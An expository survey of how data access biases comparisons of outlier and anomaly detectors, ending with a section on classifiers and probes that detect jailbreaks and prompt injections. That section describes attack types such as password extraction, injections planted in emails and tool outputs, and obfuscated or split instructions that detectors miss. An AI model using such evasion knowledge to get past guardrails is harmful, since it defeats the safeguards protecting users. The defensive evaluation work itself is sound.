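| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 0.985 | 0.901 | 0.988 | 0.982 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.992 | 0.929 | 0.993 | 0.982 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.955 | 0.896 | 0.981 | 0.980 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 0.852 | 0.911 | 0.974 | 0.964 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 0.855 | 0.930 | 0.980 | 0.966 |
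| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.938 | 0.856 | 0.972 | 0.899 |

The Mahalanobis detector beats ODIN in all six rows, whether both detectors are tuned on outliers or neither is. Unequal access would have changed the ranking in three of those rows, where ODIN tuned on outliers beats the Mahalanobis detector without that tuning.

The size of the lead did change. On CIFAR-10 with TinyImageNet outliers, the two detectors are almost level when tuned on those outliers, but the Mahalanobis detector leads by 0.081 when tuned without them. The gap widens even more in the detection rate at a 5% false-positive rate, which falls from 92.4% to 51.9% for ODIN and from 95.0% to 90.9% for the Mahalanobis detector.

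These differences aren't purely due to tuning. Hsu and colleagues ran only the untuned versions and copied the tuned scores from Lee and colleagues' paper, which used the same type of network. In two of the CIFAR-100 rows, ODIN scores higher without outliers to tune on, which would be odd if tuning were the only difference.

Hsu and colleagues also proposed a detector that needs no outliers. They argue that a classifier's probability for a class assumes that the image belongs to one of the known classes. For an outlier, the joint probability of belonging to a known class and being a dog might be 0.09, and the probability of belonging to a known class might be 0.1. The classifier outputs the ratio, 0.9, which looks confident. They therefore built a network that computes each raw score by dividing one quantity by another, hoping that the two quantities would behave like these probabilities.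 They used only the numerator to detect outliers. The version they found most robust beat the tuned Mahalanobis detector in five of the six rows. Access to outliers can't explain that lead, because only the Mahalanobis detector had them. With a different network, ResNet-34, the tuned Mahalanobis detector was slightly better.

Detectors can also be tuned on the normal images they are tested on. In an updated version of *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019), Macêdo, Ren and colleagues object that Hsu and colleagues used the same CIFAR images to choose $\varepsilon$ and to test the detectors, which may have inflated the results. The effect is probably small, because choosing one value out of six leaves little room for overfitting.

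### When a setting is wrong

A cleaner comparison keeps the trained network the same and changes only the detector's settings. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) did this for 16 pairs of normal and outlier datasets in *No True State-of-the-Art?*. Without outliers to tune on, they set $T$ to 1,000 and $\varepsilon$ to 0 for ODIN, and used only one layer and no added noise for the Mahalanobis detector. When tuning on outliers, they tried every setting in a grid on the test pair itself and reported the best result, so the tuned scores are an upper limit on what tuning within that grid could achieve.

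The overall ranking was again the same with and without tuning. The Mahalanobis detector beat ODIN on 12 of the 16 pairs without tuning and on 11 with it. But the winner changed on some pairs. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data and SVHN as the outliers, the Mahalanobis detector led by 0.881 to 0.812 without tuning, while ODIN led by 0.962 to 0.943 when both detectors used their best settings.

Tajwar and colleagues found no principled way to choose $\varepsilon$ without outliers. The best value depended on the normal data, the outliers and the number of training images. For CIFAR-100 and SVHN, it was 0.01 for a network trained on all the images and 0.1 for one trained on a tenth of them. Each network did very badly with the other's value. They warn that an arbitrary positive value can make ODIN worse than the softmax baseline, so they set $\varepsilon$ to zero. With that setting, ODIN still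 beat the baseline on 14 of the 16 pairs.

With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, Hsu and colleagues' version of ODIN, which was tuned without outliers, had a lower AUROC than the softmax baseline on five of eight outlier datasets. But when both methods flagged 5% of normal images, it caught more outliers than the baseline on seven of the eight, so whether it did worse than the baseline depends on the measure.

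In one result from Tajwar and colleagues, the ranking of two detectors depends on whether one of them was tuned on outliers. They proposed a detector called POD, which computes an image's average distance from 20 stored training images of each class and uses the smallest average. POD needs no tuning on outliers. For networks trained on a tenth of the data, it beat the untuned Mahalanobis detector on 10 of the 16 pairs but the tuned one on only 6.

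### Whether a small tuning set is harmless

A defender of ODIN could reply that a few tuning images do little harm, since they determine only two numbers. Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN on each of their seven outlier datasets in turn, tested it on all seven, and concluded that the choice of tuning outliers appeared unimportant.

Their results mostly support this for CIFAR-10. With DenseNet, six of the seven tuning datasets led to the same settings. Two of those six contained only random noise, which anyone can generate without knowing what outliers to expect. The exception was a set of crops from LSUN, which led to $\varepsilon=0$. Tuning on those crops raised the share of outliers that ODIN missed on iSUN, another dataset of scenes, from 6.3% to 12.6%, but ODIN still did better than the softmax baseline, which missed 37.2%. With a different network, ODIN also beat the baseline on every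 dataset of photographs, whichever outliers they used for tuning.

However, this test covers a narrow range of outliers. Five of the seven datasets are cropped or shrunken photographs from three collections, and the other two are noise. Tajwar and colleagues tested a wider range and found that the benefit of tuning was very uneven. For networks trained on all the data, the best settings raised ODIN's AUROC by 0.005 or less on 12 of the 16 dataset pairs and by 0.049 to 0.150 on the other four. For networks trained on a tenth of the data, the best settings raised ODIN's AUROC on CIFAR-10 and SVHN from 0.555 to 0.935, compared with 0.605 for the softmax baseline.

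The reply holds for most of these pairs but fails badly for a few, and a reader who sees only the tuned score can't tell whether it holds for a given pair. The tuning sets also weren't tiny. When Liang and colleagues varied the number of tuning images from 200 to 2,000, ODIN's results stabilized only above about 1,000. The number of images may also matter less than the number of settings tuned on them, because a method with more settings has more ways to fit the tuning outliers.

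### A third dataset for testing

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, designed a test called OD-test to measure this kind of overfitting. It uses three datasets at a time:

1. The method learns from a source dataset, which defines what counts as normal.
2. It chooses its settings and threshold by separating held-out source images from a second dataset of outliers.
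3. It then has to separate new source images from a third dataset of outliers, which it has never seen.

For example, a method could be trained on CIFAR-10, have its threshold set using handwritten digits, and be tested on TinyImageNet. Shafaei and colleagues ran 34 versions of detection methods on all 308 compatible combinations of three datasets, for a total of 10,472 runs. They also ran 22 versions the conventional way, tuning and testing on the same outlier dataset. They measured accuracy on equal numbers of normal images and outliers, so guessing would give 50%.

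The conventional test greatly overstated how well some methods detect outliers. A plain classifier trained to separate the source images from the tuning outliers was almost perfect on those two datasets, but averaged only 68% on the third. In general, the conventional test was more likely to overstate the performance of methods with more freedom to fit the tuning outliers. Training the plain classifier adjusted a whole network to them, while tuning ODIN adjusted only $T$, $\varepsilon$ and a threshold. ODIN was the best method on the datasets with larger images, but no method averaged above 78% there.

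Some rankings were the same in both tests. A simple detector based on an image's distance from its nearest training image beat both the softmax baseline and a more compute-intensive method that averages five networks. But OD-test doesn't distinguish a worse score from a badly placed threshold. A method could still rank the new outliers below the normal images and lose accuracy because the threshold it learned from other outliers was misplaced. AUROC would have shown how much of the drop came from each cause.

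### Tuning on left-out classes

Researchers still tune on outliers from the test datasets. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes the practice in OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark. OpenOOD takes its tuning outliers from TinyImageNet when the normal data are CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and from OpenImage-O for two versions of the larger ImageNet dataset. Both collections also appear among the test outliers. Researchers call many of the benchmark's detectors "post-hoc" because the network needs no further training, but they may still have used outliers to choose the detectors' settings.

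Mondal and colleagues found that the choice of tuning outliers could change the ranking of recent detectors. They propose making substitute outliers from the normal training data. They leave out $M$ classes at random, train a network on the rest, and treat images from the missing classes as outliers for that network. They repeat this with $N$ random choices of classes and draw $S$ samples of images each time. The detector's settings $\phi$ are those that minimise the average loss

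$$\ell(\phi \mid M) = \frac{1}{NS}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{S} L\big(\phi;\, f_i,\, A_{ij},\, B_{ij}\big),$$

where $f_i$ is the $i$-th network, $A_{ij}$ is a sample from the classes it knows and $B_{ij}$ is a sample from the classes it doesn't. The loss $L$ is low when the detector separates the two samples well. They then use the chosen settings with the original network, which has trained on every class. This assumes that good settings carry over from one network to the other. It also takes a lot of computing, since CIFAR-10 alone required 50 extra networks.

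They compared five detectors tuned in this way with the same detectors tuned on OpenOOD's outliers. All five change or compare the network's internal activations, but they have different numbers of settings. The table gives each detector's average change in AUROC over eight results, one for near outliers (similar to the normal images) and one for far outliers on each of four normal datasets.

| Detector | Number of settings | Average change without OpenOOD's outliers | Largest drop |
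|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 1 | −0.001 | 0.014 |
| ASH | 1 | +0.002 | 0.013 |
| KNN | 1 | −0.003 | 0.017 |
| VRA | 3 | −0.012 | 0.030 |
| PLF | 7 | −0.013 | 0.034 |

The detectors with more settings lose more, which fits the pattern in OD-test. On CIFAR-10, this changes the ranking. For both near and far outliers, PLF ranks second of the five when tuned on OpenOOD's outliers and fourth when tuned on left-out classes, although the gaps between the middle three are small. KNN is first and ASH last either way.

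Some of the losses may come from the substitute outliers rather than the lack of real ones. On the two ImageNet datasets, the new tuning makes all five detectors worse on far outliers but improves eight of the ten results on near outliers. The left-out classes come from the same collection as the normal images, so tuning on them may prepare detectors better for near outliers. But OpenImage-O is one of the far datasets, so the detectors tuned on it also had an advantage there. The CIFAR results don't settle the matter, because TinyImageNet is one of the near datasets, yet the new tuning lowers six of the ten near results and six of the ten far results.

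Mondal and colleagues also tried two easier substitutes, images of random noise and normal images altered with the fast gradient sign method. For the detectors with several settings, left-out classes usually worked better than either, though less consistently than the paper's text suggests. The text reports that PLF did best with left-out classes on all five outlier datasets for ImageNet-1K and ResNet-50, but the table shows this for only three. The choice of substitute can greatly affect a detector with many settings. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data and handwritten digits as the outliers, PLF scored 0.518 when tuned on noise, 0.766 when tuned on altered images and 0.787 when tuned on left-out classes. KNN, which has only one setting, scored between 0.826 and 0.830 with all three.

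## Anomaly detectors compared with a plain classifier given the same outliers

Researchers can use outliers to train a detector as well as to choose its settings. They have designed specialised training methods for this because they assumed an ordinary classifier would learn to recognise only the kinds of outlier it had trained on. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, tested that assumption by giving an ordinary classifier the same outliers as the specialised methods. On average, the classifier did at least as well as those methods on two standard benchmarks of photographs.

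The task was anomaly detection, which is like the outlier detection described above except that the normal images have no class labels, so a detector can't rely on the confidence of a classifier trained on those classes.

### Deep SVDD and outlier exposure

Deep SVDD, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, trains only on normal images. A neural network $\phi_\theta$ turns each image $x_i$ into a point in space, and training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to bring these points close to a fixed centre $c$. It does this by minimising the average squared distance from $c$ over the $n$ training images:

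$$\frac{\|\phi_\theta(x_1)-c\|^2 + \dots + \|\phi_\theta(x_n)-c\|^2}{n}.$$

The anomaly score of a new image is its squared distance from $c$. The network is meant to learn features that normal images share, so that an image without them is farther from $c$.

Outlier exposure means also training on auxiliary images known not to be normal. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, proposed adding a second term to whatever loss a detector already minimises:

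$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{normal}}\big[L(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \text{outliers}}\big[L_{\text{OE}}(x')\big].$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the outliers count. For the softmax baseline, the second term trains the classifier to give every class the same probability for an outlier. With outliers from a large collection of web images, the baseline's average AUROC rose from 0.893 to 0.978 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.731 to 0.879 on CIFAR-100.

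The training outliers were stand-ins for the test outliers, drawn from different datasets. They still had to be realistic, because when Hendrycks and colleagues used noise-distorted images instead, the classifier memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting new outliers.

### The specialised methods and the plain classifier

The strongest specialised method at the time was GT+, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*. It transforms each normal image, for example by rotating it, and trains a network to recognise the transformation. The network's predictions tend to be less confident on unfamiliar images, so the method treats low confidence as a sign of an anomaly. Outlier exposure also trains the network to make low-confidence predictions on the outliers.

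Ruff and colleagues added a method of their own, the hypersphere classifier (HSC), and compared it with a plain binary classifier. Both learn to separate normal images from outliers by minimising the same cross-entropy loss, but they turn the point $\phi_\theta(x)$ into a probability differently. The plain classifier divides the space with a flat boundary and treats everything on one side as normal, however far away it lies. HSC sets the probability that an image is normal to

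$$p(\text{normal} \mid x) = \exp\big(-\|\phi_\theta(x)\|^2\big),$$

so only points near the origin count as normal. At a distance of 0.5 the probability is 0.78, and at a distance of 2 it is 0.02. Without outliers, the HSC loss becomes the Deep SVDD loss with its centre at the origin. Researchers still use this kind of loss. *AP-OOD* (2026) applies it to text.

The usual argument for enclosing normal data in a compact region, as HSC does, is that training outliers never cover every kind of anomaly. A flat boundary may leave a new kind on the normal side, while a small sphere excludes most of the space.

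Ruff and colleagues used the same network and data for HSC and the plain classifier, so the comparison isolates the choice between them. They gave HSC one advantage by trying four distance functions for it on the CIFAR-10 benchmark itself, with AUROCs from 0.925 to 0.961, and using the best.

### Results with the same outliers

In the one-versus-rest benchmark, the detector trains on one CIFAR-10 class, such as airplanes, plus the outliers. It then has to give higher anomaly scores to images from the other nine classes than to new images of airplanes. Ruff and colleagues repeated this with each class as the normal one and averaged the results. They did the same for 30 ImageNet classes.

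They took their outliers from the same collections as the GT+ experiments, after removing the benchmark's own classes. The table also includes results without outliers, some taken from the same group's follow-up, *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2022).

| Method | CIFAR-10, no outliers | CIFAR-10, with outliers | ImageNet, no outliers | ImageNet, with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
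| GT+ | 0.901 | 0.956 | 0.848 | 0.857 |
| Deep SVDD, or HSC with outliers | 0.648 | 0.959 | 0.611 | 0.973 |
| Plain classifier | – | 0.961 | – | 0.977 |

The plain classifier has no score without outliers because it would have only one class to learn from.

On CIFAR-10, the plain classifier beats GT+ trained without outliers by 0.060. The decomposition from the first section splits this gain into 0.956 − 0.901 = 0.055 from the outliers and 0.961 − 0.956 = 0.005 from the method. The 0.005 difference is too small to show which method is better, especially as Ruff and colleagues copied the GT+ scores from the earlier paper and used a different network. When both methods use outliers, GT+ scores higher on seven of the ten classes. The plain classifier has the higher average mainly because it does much better on airplanes, at 0.964 against 0.904.

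On ImageNet, the same calculation gives nearly the opposite result. Of the 0.129 gain, 0.009 comes from the outliers and 0.120 from the method. Here Ruff and colleagues used the same network as the GT+ experiments, so the network doesn't explain the gap. The outliers raised GT+'s score by only 0.009, but they mattered more to other methods. The plain classifier can't work without them, and HSC scores 0.362 higher than Deep SVDD, its counterpart without outliers.

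The ranking of GT+ and the Deep SVDD family therefore depends on access to outliers. GT+ leads by 0.253 on CIFAR-10 and 0.237 on ImageNet without outliers, but HSC leads by 0.003 and 0.116 when both can train on them. The transformations in GT+ are a good way to learn about normal images when nothing else is available, but they add little or nothing once the detector can train on realistic outliers.

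The follow-up also includes CSI, a newer method that scored 0.943 on CIFAR-10 and 0.916 on ImageNet without outliers. The plain classifier beats both scores, but nobody had built a version of CSI that trains on outliers, so we can't tell how much of the classifier's lead comes from the outliers.

### A baseline that was too weak

In their 2019 paper, Hendrycks and colleagues had already compared GT+ with a supervised classifier trained on the same outliers. The classifier used the focal loss, a variant of cross-entropy meant for imbalanced classes. Its reported AUROC on ImageNet was 0.561, which is close to guessing, and GT+ with outliers appeared to lead by 0.296.

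Ruff and colleagues' own implementation of the focal-loss classifier scored 0.975, which put GT+ behind by 0.118. On CIFAR-10, the classifier's score rose from 0.873 to 0.958, which turned a GT+ lead of 0.083 into a near tie.

Ruff and colleagues couldn't find out what had gone wrong because the code for the original experiment wasn't public. They suggest that the original batches, unlike theirs, may not have contained equal numbers of normal images and outliers. The main parameter of the focal loss doesn't seem to be the cause, since changing it made little difference.

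A fair comparison therefore requires training the baseline well, in addition to giving it the same data. The original focal-loss classifier scored worse on ImageNet with outliers than Deep SVDD did without them. That can happen even with a correct implementation, for example when the classifier is trained on the wrong kind of outlier, but it should prompt a check of the implementation.

### How many outliers the classifier needed

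Ruff and colleagues varied the number of outliers from one to the full collection. On ImageNet, the plain classifier needed only 64 random outliers to beat GT+, which had trained on tens of thousands. It needed about 256 to beat CSI, a stronger method. On CIFAR-10, it needed 128 to compete with the best methods that used no outliers.

The outliers didn't have to be varied either. A classifier trained to separate automobiles from beavers worked well as an automobile detector, even though the test contained no beavers.

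HSC did better than the plain classifier when outliers were very scarce, but the plain classifier overtook it at about 8 outliers on CIFAR-10 and about 32 on ImageNet. To see how much the choice of outliers matters, Liznerski and colleagues trained each method with a single outlier and searched for the best and worst ones. With the best outlier for each method, HSC scored 0.777 on CIFAR-10 and the plain classifier scored 0.699. On ten ImageNet classes, HSC scored 0.793 and the plain classifier scored 0.755. HSC also did better with the worst outliers, which reduced the plain classifier's score on ImageNet to 0.263, far below chance.

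These figures show how sensitive the methods are, but a developer couldn't expect to match the best results. Liznerski and colleagues used the test anomalies to choose that one image, by searching for the outliers that gave the highest AUROC on the test set.

### Why so few might be enough

Ruff and colleagues suggest that photographs are unusually informative because they contain structure at many scales, from fine textures to whole shapes. If so, one photograph of a beaver provides many examples of features that don't occur in photographs of automobiles.

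To test this, they blurred 64 ImageNet outliers by increasing amounts, which removes the fine detail first. Even slight blurring made both HSC and the plain classifier much worse, and with enough blurring HSC overtook the classifier.

This fits the explanation, but because they blurred only the outliers, a detector could instead have learned to separate sharp images from blurry ones, which doesn't help when all the test images are sharp. A later experiment, in which Liznerski and colleagues repeated their search for the best single outlier after removing fine detail from every image, including the normal and test images, gives this alternative some support. On CIFAR-10, HSC's score fell only from 0.777 to 0.775, and the plain classifier's from 0.699 to 0.685. Results with one carefully chosen outlier may not carry over to 64 random ones, so the question remains open.

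### Where the result stops holding

None of the training outliers belonged to the anomaly classes in the test, so the plain classifier didn't win by memorising those classes. But the outliers and test anomalies were all everyday photographs, and random photographs are much less useful for detecting other kinds of anomaly. On MVTec-AD, a dataset of manufacturing defects such as damaged screws, HSC with ImageNet outliers reached an AUROC of about 0.70 and the plain classifier 0.66, compared with about 0.99 for the best specialised method.

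*RODEO* (2025) reports a similar pattern. When trained on a fixed set of ImageNet outliers, its detector scored 87.3 on CIFAR-10 but only 61.8 on head CT scans. Training on outliers adapted to the scans raised the head CT score to 87.3.

Handwritten digits are another exception. With handwritten letters as outliers, Ruff and colleagues found that HSC beat the plain classifier on MNIST however many classes of letter they included. Liznerski and colleagues later found a near tie with the full set of letters (0.982 for HSC and 0.984 for the plain classifier), but the plain classifier needed many letters to reach that score, while HSC did well with just one. Deep SVDD had already reached 0.976 without any outliers, so they added little.

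Pre-training can also supply the missing data. Liznerski and colleagues used CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images paired with text, to test whether an image matched "a photo of" the normal class better than "a photo of something". This needed no outliers or normal images, yet it scored 0.985 on CIFAR-10 and 0.999 on ImageNet. CLIP had probably learned from many images of the same kinds as the test anomalies, so it is hard to say that this detector had no access to anomalies. Liznerski and colleagues raise the same concern, but note that when CLIP's developers removed images that overlapped with their own tests, it made little difference on average. On MNIST, the same approach scored only 0.590.

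### Labels against algorithms in recent benchmarks

Ruff and colleagues called for harder benchmarks, which are still needed. In *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection*, Röchner, Kammler and colleagues (2025) found that just checking each feature for extreme values could compete with the best deep detectors on current benchmarks.

*Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi, 2026) compared 14 detectors on synthetic data, varying the number of labelled faulty examples they received. Methods that ignore labels did best with fewer than 20 faulty examples. Methods that use labels improved sharply at around 30 to 50 faulty examples, while extra healthy examples mostly made little difference.

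The largest of these studies is *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (Yao, Hou and colleagues, 2026), with 36 algorithms, 61 datasets and over 700,000 experiments. In one part, Yao and colleagues labelled between 1% and 100% of the training anomalies and gave the same labels to specialised anomaly detectors and general-purpose classifiers. The table gives the best area under the precision-recall curve for each type. This score is higher when a detector catches more of the anomalies and when false alarms are a smaller share of what it flags.

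| Anomalies labelled | Tables, specialised | Tables, general | Images, specialised | Images, general | Text, specialised | Text, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.555 | 0.521 | 0.520 | 0.461 | 0.272 | 0.278 |
| 10% | 0.691 | 0.715 | 0.694 | 0.660 | 0.513 | 0.478 |
| 50% | 0.816 | 0.842 | 0.790 | 0.764 | 0.668 | 0.568 |
| 100% | 0.864 | 0.883 | 0.826 | 0.808 | 0.741 | 0.686 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that specialised methods are best only when labels are extremely scarce. The scores support this for tables of data. With 1% of anomalies labelled, the specialised method DevNet beats CatBoost, a general classifier based on decision trees, but CatBoost is ahead from 10% onwards. For images and text, however, a specialised method is still ahead when every anomaly is labelled. The comparison somewhat favours the specialised side, because its best score is chosen from 12 methods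 and the general side's from only four.

The number of labels matters much more than the type of method. On tabular data, going from 1% to 100% of the labels raises CatBoost's score by 0.362, while the best specialised and general methods never differ by more than 0.034. A paper that gave its new method even moderately more labels than its baselines could easily produce a larger gap than the differences between these methods.

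Yao and colleagues also found a less obvious form of data access in video anomaly research. Many earlier papers saved a model at several points during training and reported the version that did best on the test set. Yao and colleagues instead used the final version of every model. AR-Net, one of the oldest methods, then came first with every set of video features they tried, ahead of newer and more complex methods. They think this is partly because using the final version hurts methods whose performance fluctuates during training.

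Zhong, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a deliberately simple supervised network called STAND for measurements over time, such as sensor readings from a water plant (*Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection*). They trained it on the first half of each of five datasets and tested 20 methods on the second half. STAND averaged 54.7 out of 100 over six performance measures, and the best method without anomaly labels averaged 47.1.

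They also trained STAND's network without labels, to reconstruct its input, and its AUROC fell from 0.809 to 0.612. This is good evidence that labels help that network. But a convolutional network trained without labels had an AUROC of 0.849, higher than STAND's with labels. About three quarters of STAND's lead in the overall score comes from two measures that members of the same group proposed in earlier papers.

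The number of labelled failures needed also depends on the measure. On one of those two measures, which rewards confident and consistent predictions, STAND overtook competing deep detectors after five to seven failures. Averaged over all six measures, it was still behind two methods that use no labels after 12 failures on one dataset. In the water-plant data, STAND missed a sharp drop in a tank's water level because the training half contained no failure of that kind. The label-free methods that Zhong and colleagues plotted alongside it missed the drop too.

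## Prompt-attack classifiers tested on datasets they were trained on

Researchers also train classifiers to distinguish jailbreaks and prompt injections from benign prompts. They often pool several public datasets, because no single one covers every kind of attack, and set aside a random share of the prompts for testing. The classifier is therefore tested on new prompts from the same datasets it was trained on.

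This matters because many of these datasets contain only attacks or only benign prompts, so a classifier that recognises the dataset can infer the label. For example, researchers use old emails from the energy company Enron as benign data. If nothing else in the pool looks like office email, a classifier can label these prompts correctly by learning that office emails are harmless. This is the same kind of shortcut as the app-store address in the Android malware experiment.

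*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measures how much such a test can overstate performance. Its benchmark pools 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Fomin merged two datasets that share a system prompt, which left 17. Six of these contain only attacks and five contain only benign prompts. A classifier that used only a prompt's source dataset, and always predicted that dataset's more common label, would be right about 90% of the time.

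### Leaving one dataset out

Fomin trained linear probes on the activations of four language models, usually taken at the end of the user's message, and tested them in two ways. Ordinary cross-validation splits all the prompts at random into five parts and tests on each part in turn. Leave-one-dataset-out testing (LODO) removes a whole dataset $D_i$ from the collection $\mathcal{D}$, trains a probe $f$ on the rest, and tests it on the missing dataset:

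$$\mathrm{LODO}_i = \mathrm{Metric}\big(f_{\mathcal{D}\setminus D_i},\; D_i\big).$$

After 17 rounds, every prompt has a score from a probe trained without that prompt's dataset. The table gives the AUROC over all prompts together.

| Model | Cross-validation | Leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

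Part of the drop may come from pooling the scores of 17 probes. If one probe gives lower scores overall than another, the pooled AUROC can fall even though each probe ranks its own test dataset well. On Llama, the best threshold did vary, from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. But the ranking within a dataset could also be poor. The AUROC was 0.994 on one dataset and only 0.655 on BIPIA, a large set of instructions planted in emails, code and tables.

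Six of the datasets have official test sets, so Fomin could compare accuracy with and without training data from the same source. The gap ranged from 1 to 25 percentage points. In a dataset called Mosscap, the Llama probe caught 99.5% of the attempts to extract a secret password when its training data included examples from the same source, and 79.4% when it didn't. On the Enron emails, the false-positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4% without same-source training data.

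Accuracy fell most, from 94.5% to 69.1%, on a dataset that is half attacks and half benign prompts. Recognising this dataset doesn't reveal whether a prompt is an attack, so the probe must also have learned patterns that separate attacks from benign prompts in this dataset but not elsewhere.

Leaving out one dataset can also remove a whole type of attack. Mosscap, for instance, supplied nearly all the password attempts. To measure this effect, Fomin left out all the datasets of a given type together. Compared with leaving out one dataset at a time, accuracy fell by another 26.5 points on plainly worded harmful requests, but by only about 1 point on jailbreaks and on indirect injections. Training on other datasets of jailbreaks or indirect injections apparently did little to prepare the probe for a new dataset of the same type.

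### How much the dataset shortcut explains

Fomin also trained a classifier to identify the dataset each prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. This shows that the attack probes could have used the source dataset as a shortcut, but not that they did. Password attempts and office emails differ in content as well as format, so even a good attack detector would probably use features that help tell them apart.

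The dataset classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Researchers hope that each number corresponds to a recognisable concept. To find features that depended on particular datasets, Fomin compared the weight $w_j$ that a probe gives feature $j$ when trained on everything with its weight $w_j^{(-i)}$ when dataset $i$ is missing:

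$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

A value near 1 means that the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is left out. One feature kept only 3% of its weight when a single dataset was left out. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if it could lose more than half its weight this way. By that definition, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama (28%) were shortcuts, as were 44% on Gemma. On Llama, the share ranged from 14% to 56% depending on the cut-off.

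Removing those 14 features barely changed the results, so Fomin doesn't claim that they cause the gap. In a second experiment, Fomin removed the 16 directions in the raw activations that best identified the dataset. This made the probe 1.75 points worse on average on unfamiliar datasets, while removing random directions made almost no difference. Some of the information that identifies a dataset therefore also seems to help identify attacks. None of the seven standard fixes that Fomin tried, such as giving small datasets more weight, raised average accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

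### Methods trained on the same prompts

Fomin trained several kinds of classifier on the same prompts, so unequal access to attack data can't explain the differences in their performance. On Llama, a probe on raw activations had a leave-one-dataset-out AUROC of 0.912, compared with 0.838 for a probe on sparse-autoencoder features. The two probes used different layers, but a raw-activation probe on the autoencoder's layer did about as well as the first probe, so the choice of layer doesn't explain the gap.

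About 5 points of the raw probe's 7.3-point lead in average accuracy come from BIPIA, the largest dataset. The autoencoder probe was more accurate on 9 of the 17 datasets. On Gemma, the autoencoder probe also had the higher average accuracy, 76.2% to 68.3%. The comparison is fair because both methods had access to the same data, but which method is better still depends on the language model and the mix of datasets.

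A matched-data baseline shows a similar pattern. It measures the Mahalanobis distance from a prompt's activations to the average activations for attacks and for benign prompts. On Llama, its average accuracy was 76.0%, against 81.8% for the raw probe, but the baseline did better on 9 of the 17 datasets. The raw probe's higher average came mainly from two sets of indirect injections.

### The probe against ready-made guardrails

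Fomin also compared the Llama probe with three guardrails that had not been trained on the benchmark. These were Meta's classifiers Prompt Guard 2 and LlamaGuard, and Llama-3.1-8B itself, asked to judge whether a prompt is safe. Fomin works for Zenity, a security vendor, and so may have a commercial interest in how such products compare.

The table gives detection rates in percent. Each guardrail's rate is followed by the probe's at the same false-positive rate. The probe's training data excludes the dataset it is tested on.

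| Attack type | Prompt Guard 2 | Probe at 0.4% | LlamaGuard | Probe at 3.0% | Llama as judge | Probe at 4.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7 | 45.8 | 97.4 | 63.9 | 85.8 | 67.0 |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5 | 20.4 | 28.9 | 55.6 | 60.0 | 62.7 |
| Indirect injections | 37.3 | 20.5 | 27.4 | 60.4 | 7.1 | 64.9 |
| Injections in tool outputs | – | 24.3 | – | 87.9 | 21.5 | 94.5 |
| Password extraction | 100.0 | 11.5 | 15.2 | 54.1 | 31.8 | 63.4 |

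The probe beats LlamaGuard and the judge on everything except plainly harmful requests, which LlamaGuard was built to catch. It beats Prompt Guard 2 only on harmful requests. Fomin states that the probe leads all three guardrails on indirect injections at matched false-positive rates, but the table contradicts this for Prompt Guard 2. At its default threshold, the probe does beat Prompt Guard 2 on jailbreaks and indirect injections, but it flags 6.8% of benign prompts, compared with 0.4% for Prompt Guard 2.

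The probe's detection rate on the password attempts depended heavily on how it was tested. When it had trained on data from the same source, it detected 99.5% of them, close to Prompt Guard 2's 100%. Leaving that source out of training lowered the rate to 79.4%, and matching Prompt Guard 2's false-positive rate lowered it to 11.5%.

Even this stricter comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method. The probe still trained on the benchmark's other datasets, while Meta trained its guardrails on different data and for partly different purposes. The judge uses the same language model as the probe but had no labelled examples. On a sample of indirect injections and benign prompts, adding three examples to the judge's instructions raised its detection rate from 11% to 46% and its false-positive rate from 1.4% to 3.5%. The probe detected 68% of the injections at about the same false-positive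 rate, but it had trained on tens of thousands of prompts.

### Withholding types of attack

A random split can be misleading even when all the data come from one source. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) generated 5,441 prompts from templates and fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small language model often used for classification. The classifier was 100% accurate on a random split, but 70.1% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt.

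On a second test set, the classifier's accuracy was 75.5%, not far above the 66.0% it would have scored by flagging everything. This set used new documents and wording, and most of its attacks belonged to three types withheld from training: obfuscated instructions, instructions split into pieces, and attacks in other languages.

The classifier's misses all came from new attack types. It caught every attack of the types it had trained on, despite the new wording. It also caught 88.1% of the split instructions, but only 18.2% of the obfuscated ones, which were reversed or written in a code such as base64. The new wording seems to have caused false alarms instead, mostly on harmless instructions inside documents.

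Akhi added only 24 obfuscated and split attacks to the training set and tested on the rest, along with all the benign prompts. This removed most of the misses and raised accuracy from 66.7% to 96.5%. Training on a quarter of the original data or using a smaller model made no consistent difference.

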